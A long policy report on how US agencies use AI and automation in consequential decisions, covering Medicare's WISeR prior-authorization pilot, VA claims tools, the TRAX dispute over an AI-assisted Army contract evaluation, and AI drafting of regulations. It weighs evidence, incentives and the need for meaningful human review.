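The health research organization KFF found that the treatments in the pilot cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, as Financial Express reported. Their average cost per use rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Screening can prevent unnecessary uses, but it doesn't lower the price of necessary ones. Medicare can do that by paying less for each, and National Law Review notes that other payment changes at CMS are already reducing spending.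 The case for screening is stronger for treatments like spinal injections, where much depends on whether a particular patient needs one.

### The first months

CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and launched it about six months later. Todd Baker, who until recently led the Ohio State Medical Association, told KFF Health News this was "quicker than normal" for the federal government. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, called it "an aggressive rollout". Some companies' websites for submitting requests weren't ready in time. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* told doctors to send requests through their MAC until the sites opened, and warned that this could take longer than 72 hours.

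In Ohio, the site didn't work for months, and an executive at a urology group estimated that requests took two weeks. Arizona doctors reported spending more than an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation with a company clinician, then waiting weeks for it. These accounts come from Washington Post reporting summarized by HEALTH CARE un-covered, and people with bad experiences are more likely to talk to reporters. But CMS also found problems. In the first three months, it asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective action plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reported that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan because the company was missing its deadlines.

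Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He drove home and came back about a month later for the injection. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt.

Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state who couldn't walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for Virtix to deny his injection and another four weeks for approval. If his doctor won that approval by resubmitting the request, Virtix earned nothing from the denial, which is how the payment rule is meant to work, but Edgerly still spent seven weeks in pain. Late answers can lower a company's quality score, but this reduces its payments by at most a tenth.

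The available approval rates come from two states. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that doctors got approval on the first attempt for 62% of requests. In Washington, one contractor had approved 47% of the requests it decided by March 30, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. The low rates could mean that many treatments were unnecessary, that doctors hadn't learned which records to send, or that the companies were too strict. A fair test would have independent specialists judge a random sample of denials without knowing the company's decision. The number of successful appeals would be a weaker guide, because so few patients can afford to get the treatment first and argue about payment later.

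The best evidence on the number of treatments comes from Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, who used records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 49,000 clinics to compare changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country. This method removes national trends unrelated to the pilot. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other screened treatments fell by 19.5% (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Use of treatments outside the pilot didn't change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

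Neprash said the study couldn't yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of the missing treatments may also have been delayed rather than abandoned. The drop therefore doesn't show that the savings exceed the cost of added errors, which is the third premise of the argument for replacing staff.

### Exemptions for doctors with high approval rates

CMS has changed the pilot since it began. From April, a company could approve part of a request and earn a payment for denying the rest. CMS also planned to exempt some doctors from screening, starting in Washington on July 6 and adding the other states each quarter. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least 10 requests and have at least 90% of them approved. Many will find that difficult with approval rates like those in Texas, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

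The companies run the exemption program and can set its threshold at 90% or lower. They may have a financial incentive to exempt doctors whose requests are rarely denied, because approvals cost money to process and earn nothing. They earn more by continuing to screen doctors whose requests are often borderline.

### The contractor has the software and the motive

At NEH, government employees wrote the ChatGPT prompt, and a court could order the government to produce it. In Michigan, contractors built the software, but the state collected the penalties. In WISeR, the same company runs the software, employs the clinician who must confirm each denial, and gets paid if the denial stands. A clinician who rejects a denial therefore costs her employer money. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would also push her to confirm denials.

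CMS still has considerable control. It sets the criteria, audits the companies' decisions and can end their participation. The companies must keep records supporting each decision and share them if there is an appeal. But those records may show which criterion a patient supposedly failed, and not how the software picked out that criterion or how often it wrongly does so. To find that out, CMS needs access to the software and enough experts to test it.

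CMS refused repeated requests from Congress to release the contracts and the companies' applications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records, including any tests of the software's accuracy, and obtained about 1,800 pages. EFF says the public still knows little about the AI systems the companies use.

The documents did show that Zyter, the Arizona company, uses software infrastructure from Palantir, a large government contractor, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*. That doesn't mean Palantir's software helps decide who gets treatment. But if another company's product caused an error in a denial, CMS might have to go through Zyter to trace the error.

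### Attempts to stop the pilot

In May 2026, GAO determined that WISeR was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress and gives Congress a fast way to repeal them. CMS hadn't submitted WISeR. Democrats including Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Suzan DelBene and Greg Landsman introduced resolutions to repeal the pilot. The Senate defeated the attempt along party lines on July 16 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

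Opposition had looked less partisan in the House. On June 9, the Republican-majority Appropriations Committee approved an amendment by voice vote to block funding for WISeR and similar programs in fiscal year 2027. By the end of June, the full House hadn't voted on the spending bill, and an article in National Law Review predicted that the amendment would fail in the Senate. More than 60 members of Congress signed a letter led by Representative Mark Pocan, a Wisconsin Democrat, asking CMS to wind down the pilot by the end of 2026.

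The pilot was still running in the fall. HEALTH CARE un-covered says CMS reportedly plans to extend screening to cancer care, MRI scans, air ambulances and cardiac catheterization, a procedure for examining or treating the heart. A delay of several weeks could harm those patients much more than someone waiting for a pain injection.

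## Veterans' disability claims

A federal employee decides each VA disability claim, and officials say that won't change. This differs from Medicare's pilot, where the clinician who confirms a denial works for a contractor. VA's disability program paid more than $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony by Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist.

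### From claim to decision

Two kinds of claims examiner handle a typical claim. A service representative gathers the evidence and later authorizes the payment, according to job descriptions on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. In between, a rater decides whether military service caused the condition and how disabling it is. The rater expresses the disability as a percentage, which determines the monthly payment.

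The law requires VA to help veterans obtain evidence, including medical examinations, which contractors often carry out. For some conditions, VA presumes that service was the cause if the veteran served in a certain place at a certain time. The PACT Act of 2022 extended this presumption to many illnesses linked to burn pits and other toxic exposures, which greatly increased the number of claims. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask a second VA reviewer to look at it (a "higher-level review") or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

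VA introduced its main software tool for disability claims, Automated Decision Support, in December 2021. The tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. It collects a veteran's records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary for the rater. U.S. Medicine reported that VA also uses AI to fill in memos about toxic exposure. The table shows how software and employees divide the work on a claim that goes through the tool.

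| Step | Software | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Collects records and summarizes them | Looks for anything missing |
| Medical examination | Orders one if it finds too little evidence | Can order one that the software didn't |
| Rating | Shows which requirements the evidence seems to meet, and calculates the payment | Decides the cause and the percentage |
| Payment | Helps produce the letter | Authorizes the payment |
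| Appeal | None | Reviews the decision |

Margarita Devlin, who runs VA's benefits administration, told a House committee in April 2026 that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim" (Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026)). The tool does not make the final decision, but it does decide whether a claim is ready for a rater, and a mistake at that point can lead to a denial. In the invented case of Dana Reyes, the tool might find a hearing test and a doctor's letter, treat the file as complete, and send it on without ordering an examination. The rater could still order one, but only if she noticed that Reyes needed it.

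### The July 2026 hearing

On July 13, 2026, a House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee asked VA officials about these tools. Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the tools "support human decision making; they do not replace it" (FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*).

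Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, close to the 2,600 that Haddad found in OPM's files. She said the automated tools often produced incorrect information, and that examiners felt more like "unpaid software tester[s]". The Republican chairman, Tom Barrett, also wanted a person to decide every claim. The parties disagreed mainly about whether VA still had enough people to do it.

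The American Federation of Government Employees, a union that represents many of the examiners, described the errors in more detail in its *Statement for the Record* (2026). The software sometimes gets a veteran's claimed conditions wrong, adds information about conditions the veteran never claimed, or marks a claim as ready for rating when it isn't. It also takes 15 to 30 days to process many private medical records before an examiner can see them, which can delay claims. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, and it gave no error rates. But Jason Anderson, a former rater, gave The War Horse a similar account. He called the tool "really hit or miss" and said it helped him finish more claims, though he often had to find what it had missed.

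VA has considered giving software a larger role in deciding ratings. Its list of AI projects included Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for an employee to approve. VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely. However, Thomas testified that VA expects generative AI to be capable of "preliminary adjudication". He also warned that errors in such systems are hard to detect.

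### Survivors' claims that no employee reads

Orifici was speaking about disability claims. VA already lets software approve some claims from survivors of veterans who died of a service-related condition. The software takes data from the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, approves the payment and writes the letter. If the rules don't lead to an approval, the claim goes to an employee, so the software can't deny a claim on its own. This is a major advantage over Michigan's system.

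The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated approvals of these claims from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them. The inspectors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. They didn't measure how often employees make the same mistakes, so the software may be no worse than employees.

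The explanations were much worse than the payments. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault. Some faults were minor, such as listing information in the wrong order on an internal form. But at least 7,000 notices left out the facts that VA had accepted in the survivor's favor. Those facts generally bind VA if it looks at the case again, so survivors need to know them.

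A VA analyst reported in April 2020 that the software listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report the same month without changing anything. Later reviewers were unlikely to catch the problem, because their checklist for automated decisions didn't cover everything the law requires in a letter.

The PACT Act had directed VA to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end", with employees continuing to approve claims. VA didn't disclose in its plan for Congress that software was already approving survivors' claims from start to finish. The inspectors recommended better letters, a stricter checklist and legal advice on whether the plan complied with the Act. VA agreed to these recommendations at least in part.

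Faster processing helps veterans' survivors. Richelle Gibson of the VA credited AI and automation with cutting the wait for survivors' pensions, a related benefit, from about 160 days to under 60 (MeriTalk's *VA’s OIT Staff Saving 8 Hours a Week With AI, Official Says*).

### Why claims got faster

The processing of disability claims has also sped up. The number of examiners lost comes from Budzinski. The other figures below come from VA, mostly as reported by The War Horse and MeriTalk. The backlog is the number of claims that have waited more than 125 days.

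| | 2022 | 2024 to January 2025 | Spring or summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per claim | – | 141.5 days | 80.7 days |
| Backlog | Over 175,000 | Over 400,000 | Under 76,000 |
| Accuracy per medical issue | About 97% | 90% | 94% |
| Claims examiners | Hiring under way | Over 10,000 hired since 2021 | 2,700 lost since January 2025 |

VA credits automation for much of the fall in the backlog, but the tool was already in use while the backlog was growing, so its arrival alone can't explain the fall. The examiners VA hired between 2021 and 2024 had also gained experience by 2025. According to The Fulcrum's *VA Announces Record Efficiency Amid Potential Staffing Cuts*, this hiring had allowed VA to keep up with rising claims.

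In 2025 VA also raised examiners' mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. A full-time employee normally works about 173 hours a month, so seven examiners each working 25 hours of overtime add about as many hours as one more full-time examiner.

By April 2026, VA was using the tool on about 50,000 claims a month. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims between October 1 and March 22. That is about 250,000 a month, so the tool was used on roughly one claim in five. If those claims would otherwise have taken the average time, cutting their wait to zero would have reduced the overall average by 20%, less than half of the actual 43% fall. This is only a rough limit on the tool's contribution, because it may also have freed examiners to work on other claims, and VA uses other automation.

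VA introduced the tool condition by condition and office by office, so it could measure the effect properly by comparing similar claims from the same months that did and didn't go through the tool. VA plans to apply the tool to 90% of claims by the end of 2027, and it should make this comparison first.

### Whether accuracy rose or fell

Accuracy is higher than in 2024 but lower than in 2022, so VA and its critics can each choose the comparison year that supports their case. Neither the earlier fall nor the recovery can be attributed entirely to the software, because thousands of new examiners were still learning the job when accuracy fell and have gained experience since.

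The 94% figure also counts each medical issue separately. At the April hearing, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that VA got only 83.31% of whole claims right. The two rates are consistent, since if a veteran claims three conditions and VA has a 94% chance of getting each one right, it has an 83% chance of getting all three right. Sandra Flint, a VA official, said that scoring each issue shows more clearly what went wrong. That is useful for training raters, but about one veteran in six still receives a decision with a mistake.

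Appeals suggest that VA is making more errors in gathering evidence. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, reported that VA counted about 66,000 of these errors in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in 2026. In each case, VA failed in its duty to help, for example by not ordering a necessary examination.

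VA said it was finding more errors because veterans were asking for four times as many higher-level reviews as in 2020. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so the extra requests could account for about three-quarters of the increase. They don't explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from 23% to 35%. VA didn't respond to the reporters on that point.

VA's data don't separate software errors from human ones. VA denies that the tool causes errors, but individual cases show that it can contribute to them. In 2025, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service medical records. VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an examination, and the board sent it back. Fox News reported that in an earlier test, the inspector general found that VA had wrongly decided 27% of 60 blood pressure claims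 that went through the automated system. VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its changes in December 2025.

### How posts disappear without layoffs

None of this required VA to dismiss examiners and give their work to computers. VA even excluded examiners from the government's deferred resignation offer. But when examiners left for other reasons, the department replaced very few of them. Some of the vacancies it did advertise were open mainly to current employees, so filling them would mostly move examiners between jobs without increasing their number.

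When employees leave, overtime and software help the remaining staff keep up. If the backlog keeps falling, managers can argue that they no longer need the empty posts. VA has done something similar across the department. Senator Richard Blumenthal said it eliminated more than 28,000 jobs, including unfilled ones, after over 40,000 employees left in fiscal year 2025 (Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee's *Blumenthal Confronts VA Secretary Collins over Staffing Cuts at Hearing*). Many of those jobs were in health care.

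Higher quotas can have the same effect. VA now expects top attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals to draft four decisions a week, up from three, so three attorneys must produce what four did before. VA said the change reflects these attorneys' experience and didn't attribute it to AI. Kate Kovarovic, who left the board in January, said tired attorneys would miss evidence. Claimants rely on the board to catch examiners' mistakes.

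### What a signature shows

*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes the case of Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54 and blamed chemicals at his base. VA denied his claim, writing that a doctor had found no link to his service, but Rushing said the doctor had never considered the question. The letter also mentioned medical problems he didn't have, so he concluded that someone had copied text from another veteran's file. The mistakes may have had nothing to do with AI, but a careful reader would have caught them before VA issued the decision.

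A rater's signature shows who is responsible for a decision, but not which documents she read. Some files run to thousands of pages, and a rater with a daily quota and only minutes for each file will have to rely on the summary in most cases.

Technical problems can make this worse. AFGE describes a hypothetical examiner who must finish eight claims in an eight-hour day and loses an hour when the system crashes. Her manager should reduce the quota to seven, but the union says managers don't do this consistently. If the quota stays at eight, she has to spend less time on each claim.

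Raters also need to be free to disagree with the software. The inspector general confirmed in 2025 that VA's payment calculator gave wrong results in test cases involving some complex disabilities (Dayton Daily News' *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*). VA lets examiners override its rating software, but some overrides are mistakes. A review by the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that examiners' actions had caused about $67,200 in improper payments and unnecessary examination costs, and recommended better guidance and oversight.

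VA's quality checks cover three to five claims per rater each month. A rater who relies on bad summaries may not hear about most of her mistakes unless veterans appeal. VA could record which original documents raters open before they sign a decision, then check whether reviewers send back fewer decisions from raters who open more documents.

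## The Army contract award disputed over AI errors

The official who awards a large contract works from other people's evaluations, and so may rely on a summary that software wrote. TRAX International, a Las Vegas company, alleges that AI errors in such an evaluation caused it to lose an Army contract worth about $450 million. TRAX lost at GAO in May 2026 and at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in September, but the lawsuit revealed that officials involved in the award had received AI evaluations of all three competing proposals.

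### How the Army picked the winner

White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. In May 2025, the Army asked for proposals to provide up to five and a half years of engineering support for tests there. Three companies responded, including TRAX, which does similar work at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground, and Southwest Range Services, which already held the White Sands contract.

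The Source Selection Evaluation Board reported each proposal's strengths and weaknesses to a single official, the Source Selection Authority, who weighed quality against price and chose the winner. The table gives the main results from GAO's decision on TRAX's protest, *TRAX International Corporation* (2026).

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
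| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

Under the Army's criteria, quality counted for significantly more than price. The official decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth paying $29.4 million (about 7%) more than TRAX's price.

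### The weakness in TRAX's proposal

The one weakness concerned how TRAX would reassign the current contractor's employees if it took over. The board said TRAX planned to do this by mirroring the range's organizational structure. TRAX told GAO that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and never as a way to reassign employees. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake.

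TRAX says the Army never explained how the mistake happened. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that TRAX, in a complaint filed in late July, called the mistake a "classic AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. TRAX also said that nobody on the board had checked it. The Army admits the error but does not admit that AI caused it.

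A person could have made the same mistake. The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, and an evaluator reading several long documents might have misremembered which section it was in. Whoever made the error, the board's checks missed it and it reached the selecting official's written decision, although anyone could have found the error by looking up the relevant section.

### Why GAO called the error harmless

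GAO upholds a protest only if the agency's error deprived the protester of a substantial chance of winning, and it found that this error had not. The official listed the weakness, but he relied on Southwest Range's strengths to explain why that company was better. Continuity of operations also counted for much less than management and staffing.

The ratings support GAO's conclusion. Even without the weakness, TRAX would have had one significant strength to Southwest Range's five, and each company had four ordinary strengths. TRAX argued in its lawsuit that, given the price difference, removing the weakness might reasonably have changed the result. The same rule helped TRAX in an earlier dispute over a contract it had won, when GAO agreed that Southwest Range had found a clear error but rejected the protest because the error hadn't hurt Southwest Range's chances.

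TRAX also argued that the record didn't show whether a board member or the Army's AI tool had identified the strengths that won Southwest Range the award. GAO compared several of these strengths with the proposals and found support for them. For instance, the Army had given Southwest Range credit for planning to keep the entire current workforce, but TRAX claimed it planned to keep only 97%. GAO found that the 97% referred to the start of Southwest Range's existing contract in 2019, and that the company now proposed to keep all the employees.

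This kind of check can show that a finding is accurate, but not who decided to rate it a significant strength. GAO did not discuss AI in its decision.

### What the Army disclosed in court

The Army had said the selecting official didn't use AI to evaluate proposals. But it "refused to say" whether the board had, according to TRAX's complaint, which Federal News Network quoted. More details emerged in the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court that hears contract disputes with the government.

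According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the Army had asked an analyst to test FAST TRACK, an AI platform, for possible use in future source selections, and the analyst used it to evaluate the three real proposals. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the resulting reports, on the third company's proposal, and had found it "not useable". Later declarations revealed that the contracting officer and two board members had also received the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range.

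The Army argued that the reports didn't belong in the administrative record because they had played no part in the decision. The court disagreed because the reports compared the proposals and had reached officials working on the award. The Army had to include them even if those officials had found them useless.

The reports were in the record, so the court could compare them with the board's own work. The board had supposedly found FAST TRACK's report on the third company unusable, but several passages in its own evaluation of that company were nearly identical to the report, sentence for sentence.

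Matching sentences don't prove which text came first. The government said the analyst produced the reports after the board finished its evaluations. If the analyst had given FAST TRACK the board's finished text, the software could have copied from it. The court thought it more likely that the AI report came first. Dated drafts and the platform's logs would be better evidence than the wording alone.

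### The ruling and the order to government lawyers

TRAX still lost. In a ruling reissued publicly on September 22, the court found that the AI reports on TRAX and Southwest Range overlapped little with the board's evaluations of the two companies. TRAX couldn't show that any actual error in the findings it challenged came from AI. The court held that "more is needed" to prove improper reliance, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. The best evidence of copying concerned a company that hadn't brought the case, and TRAX's claim of a hallucination remains unproven.

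The court also declined to give the board's findings less deference because of possible AI use, leaving TRAX to prove that AI had caused a problem. In August, Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, had told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced.

On October 5, the court asked for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they shouldn't be sanctioned for misrepresenting the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The timing and subject suggest that the order was issued in the TRAX case.

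The attorneys may have repeated in good faith what Army officials told them, but that might not be enough to avoid sanctions. In an earlier case brought by the company Oak Grove over an Army contract, the government also left documents out of the record and said it had believed the record was complete. PubKGroup, a publication on government contracts, reports that sanctions in that case didn't require bad faith.

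Whatever the explanation, the government's first account of who had seen the AI reports was wrong. A losing bidder would have little chance of finding this out without a lawsuit.

### Whose judgement the award was

The federal acquisition rules require the selecting official to exercise "independent judgment" and document the decision, but he doesn't have to repeat the board's work. If the board's members have read the proposals and judged what each company offers, he can decide what the differences are worth. But if software wrote the findings and the members only signed them, he is weighing differences that no person has judged. He could still truthfully say that he used no AI, even though he relied on findings that software wrote.

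TRAX alleges that the official simply adopted the board's findings. Asking a board member to defend one of those findings would be a good way to test whether the board had used its own judgement. For example, the Army counted Southwest Range's streamlined management as a significant strength. A member who had read both proposals could point to the organization charts, as GAO did. All of Southwest Range's main departments reported directly to the program manager, while several of TRAX's went through a deputy. Someone who had only approved a generated paragraph would have to check the proposals before answering.

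Jessica Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* connects AI tools with the future of "reasoned decision-making" in federal procurement. The danger is that an official will abdicate her judgement by keeping the authority to decide but letting an AI tool supply her reasons. Her signature, like a VA rater's, then wouldn't prove that she weighed the choice herself.

Written reasons have long helped courts check whether an agency thought a decision through. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order in January 2026, in *Eleit Technology v. United States*, because the technical evaluation didn't explain enough for the court to review it. A language model can write a page of explanation for every rating in seconds. Some of these explanations may be correct, but they are poor evidence that an evaluator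 reasoned about the ratings. An agency that responds to rulings like *Eleit* by generating more text could make its decisions look better reasoned without thinking harder about them.

Long before AI existed, officials signed drafts they had barely read. But if an employee wrote the draft, the official can ask the employee what a finding was based on. If software wrote it, somebody has to check the finding against the proposal.

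### Whether the ban on contracting out covers software

The acquisition rules list voting on a source selection board and awarding a contract as inherently governmental functions. Roe, Turnipseed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping Humans in Command*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, that this provision requires a human in the loop.

The provision prevents an agency from formally making software a voting member or giving it the authority to award a contract, but it doesn't limit what a federal employee may read or copy before voting. If the members of the White Sands board were all federal employees, the Army complied with the provision's wording, however much the members used FAST TRACK.

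The ban may reach further when a contractor supplies the software. If a consulting firm's employee writes the board's findings and the members sign them after a quick look, the consultant has effectively done the evaluation. Help with evaluating proposals can become inherently governmental, so there is a strong argument that this arrangement breaks the rule.

Suppose the firm instead sells the agency software that writes the same findings, and the members sign them just as quickly. A private company has still supplied the judgement that the rule reserves for federal employees. The company may also have interests of its own, for instance if it sells proposal-writing software to one of the bidders. It would be strange if the agency could avoid the ban by replacing the consultant with the company's software.

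Agencies buy a lot of software that affects awards, but the maker of a spreadsheet does not evaluate bids just because the spreadsheet adds up the scores. The budget office's "exercise of discretion" test is a sensible way to tell when a software maker is evaluating bids, since deciding that a management structure is a significant strength involves discretion and adding scores does not.

Even if courts accepted this reading, the ban would not cover in-house software, which could cause a bidder the same harm. An agency could also say, as the Army did, that its evaluators had reached their own conclusions, and a court would have to determine whether they had. The requirement of independent judgement is easier to apply because it holds regardless of who built the software. But it covers the selecting official, while the AI text at White Sands apparently entered through the board.

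### The case for AI in evaluating bids

Evaluators have to read long proposals, apply the same criteria to each and give reasons for every rating. Roe and Turnipseed want people to make the final decisions, but they accept that AI can process large amounts of material much faster than a person and make evaluations more consistent. They also point out that the Department of War's acquisition and engineering workforces have become smaller and less experienced. Companies are also using AI to write their proposals, which could give those employees more to read.

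Consistency matters because agencies must treat all bidders evenhandedly. Software can help an evaluator with this, without replacing her, by checking each proposal against the same questions and looking for strengths she credited to one company but missed in another. It might even have prevented the mirroring mistake by warning that the finding didn't match the relevant section of TRAX's proposal, if an evaluator had given it both.

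The argument for using AI to handle a large volume of proposals is weaker for a contract like White Sands, which attracted only three. If five evaluators had needed two extra weeks to check every finding against the proposals, their 400 hours would have cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. That is a small fraction of the $29.4 million price difference. Software would help more if hundreds of companies applied and the agency first needed to find the proposals with missing documents.

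Roe and Turnipseed also warn about both sides using AI. If companies tailor their proposals to the software that scores them, a high score could reflect well-chosen words more than the ability to run a missile test. Evaluators who know the work would be better able to notice this.

### Rules on AI in source selection

As of August 2026, no federal acquisition rule specifically governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network. Existing rules established who had the authority to decide, but not how much of the evaluation AI could do.

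Some defense agencies tell bidders how they may use AI in evaluations. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* cites a solicitation in which US Special Operations Command said it might use AI to summarize proposals, check them against its requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promised that government personnel would make all final judgements. Summaries and compliance checks leave most of the evaluation to people. But the White Sands board's main job was to find strengths and weaknesses, so a board that starts from AI's list has handed over part of that job.

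The White House budget office requires minimum safeguards for AI that agencies classify as "high-impact". David Timm, a partner at the law firm Burr & Forman, told Washington Technology that few civilian agencies report using such AI in bid evaluations. In his view, they have either not adopted the safeguards or not disclosed them, which makes it harder for a losing company to prove that AI affected the result. Another contractor, Salient CRGT, had accused part of the Defense Department of letting AI rather than employees evaluate bids. GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026 without deciding whether the alleged practice would have been improper.

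Roe and Turnipseed propose that agencies define when a person must be involved, audit AI-generated material, and train acquisition staff to understand the technology. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, wants solicitations to state whether and where the agency will use AI, and how employees will check its recommendations. Agencies could adopt both sets of proposals without waiting for a new rule.

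For now, a losing bidder can ask at its debriefing, the meeting where an agency explains its decision, whether AI evaluated its proposal and who received the results. The TRAX ruling gives the bidder grounds to seek any AI evaluation report that officials considered, but doesn't require agencies to keep every AI analysis they generate.

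## Writing regulations and environmental reviews

A regulation can bind a whole industry for decades. Agencies have started using language models to draft regulations, find rules they could repeal and sort public comments. Researchers have also tested the models on environmental reviews, which agencies write before approving projects such as mines and power lines. All of this work involves long documents, which language models produce quickly.

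### What the reasons in a rule are for

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must take public comments on most proposed rules and justify the final version in detail. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that a proposal can attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, and that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. The binding text may fill only a few of those pages. Much of the rest is the *preamble*, where the agency presents its evidence and answers the significant comments.

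Suppose the Transportation Department proposes a rule requiring trucking companies to check a type of brake every month with a handheld gauge. A mechanic in North Dakota comments that the gauge gives false readings below −20°F. An official phones the manufacturer, learns that the mechanic is right, changes the rule to allow a different test in winter, and explains the change in the preamble.

A language model could instead write a fluent paragraph saying that the department had considered cold weather and found the gauge reliable. If no official had looked into it, trucks would go through useless tests all winter, and the paragraph would make the problem harder to spot. The department would also have nobody to explain the choice to Congress or defend the reasons for it in court.

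### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of rule-writing with Google's Gemini model. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to ProPublica, which spoke to six staff members and saw notes of a later meeting. At that meeting Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Writing and revising a complex rule can take months or years.

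Slow rulemaking in transportation can lead to preventable deaths. If a new brake rule would prevent ten deaths a year, finishing it two years sooner would prevent twenty. But a rule that misses the hazard saves nobody, even if it is finished early, and Zerzan set a low standard for quality. According to the notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

The presenter demonstrated Gemini by asking the audience for a topic and having the model write a proposed rule on it. One employee recalled that the result seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. Another recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles, where agencies give their reasons for a rule, is "word salad".

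Department staff would check the drafts. One employee understood the presenter to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". A proofreader can correct a wrong date, but won't discover that a gauge fails in the cold if the draft never mentions it. The department also has fewer people to check drafts. According to federal data cited by ProPublica, its workforce of 57,000 had shrunk by almost 4,000 in about a year, and the losses included more than 100 attorneys.

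Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try such tools, though "with a lot of skepticism". A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but hadn't published it when ProPublica's article appeared in January 2026.

### DOGE's tool for finding rules to repeal

An agency generally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to write one. In the summer of 2025, DOGE offered the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool called SweetREX that would automate most of those steps. DOGE wanted to use it to analyze roughly 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*.

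Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, used a records request to obtain *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the guide and slides that DOGE gave HUD. The documents describe a process that starts with a spreadsheet listing each section of a regulation in its own row. The model gives a "yes" or "no" on whether a statute requires the section, and suggests deleting all or part of it. HUD's policy staff and lawyers then agree or disagree, before the software drafts the proposed repeal for the lawyers to edit.

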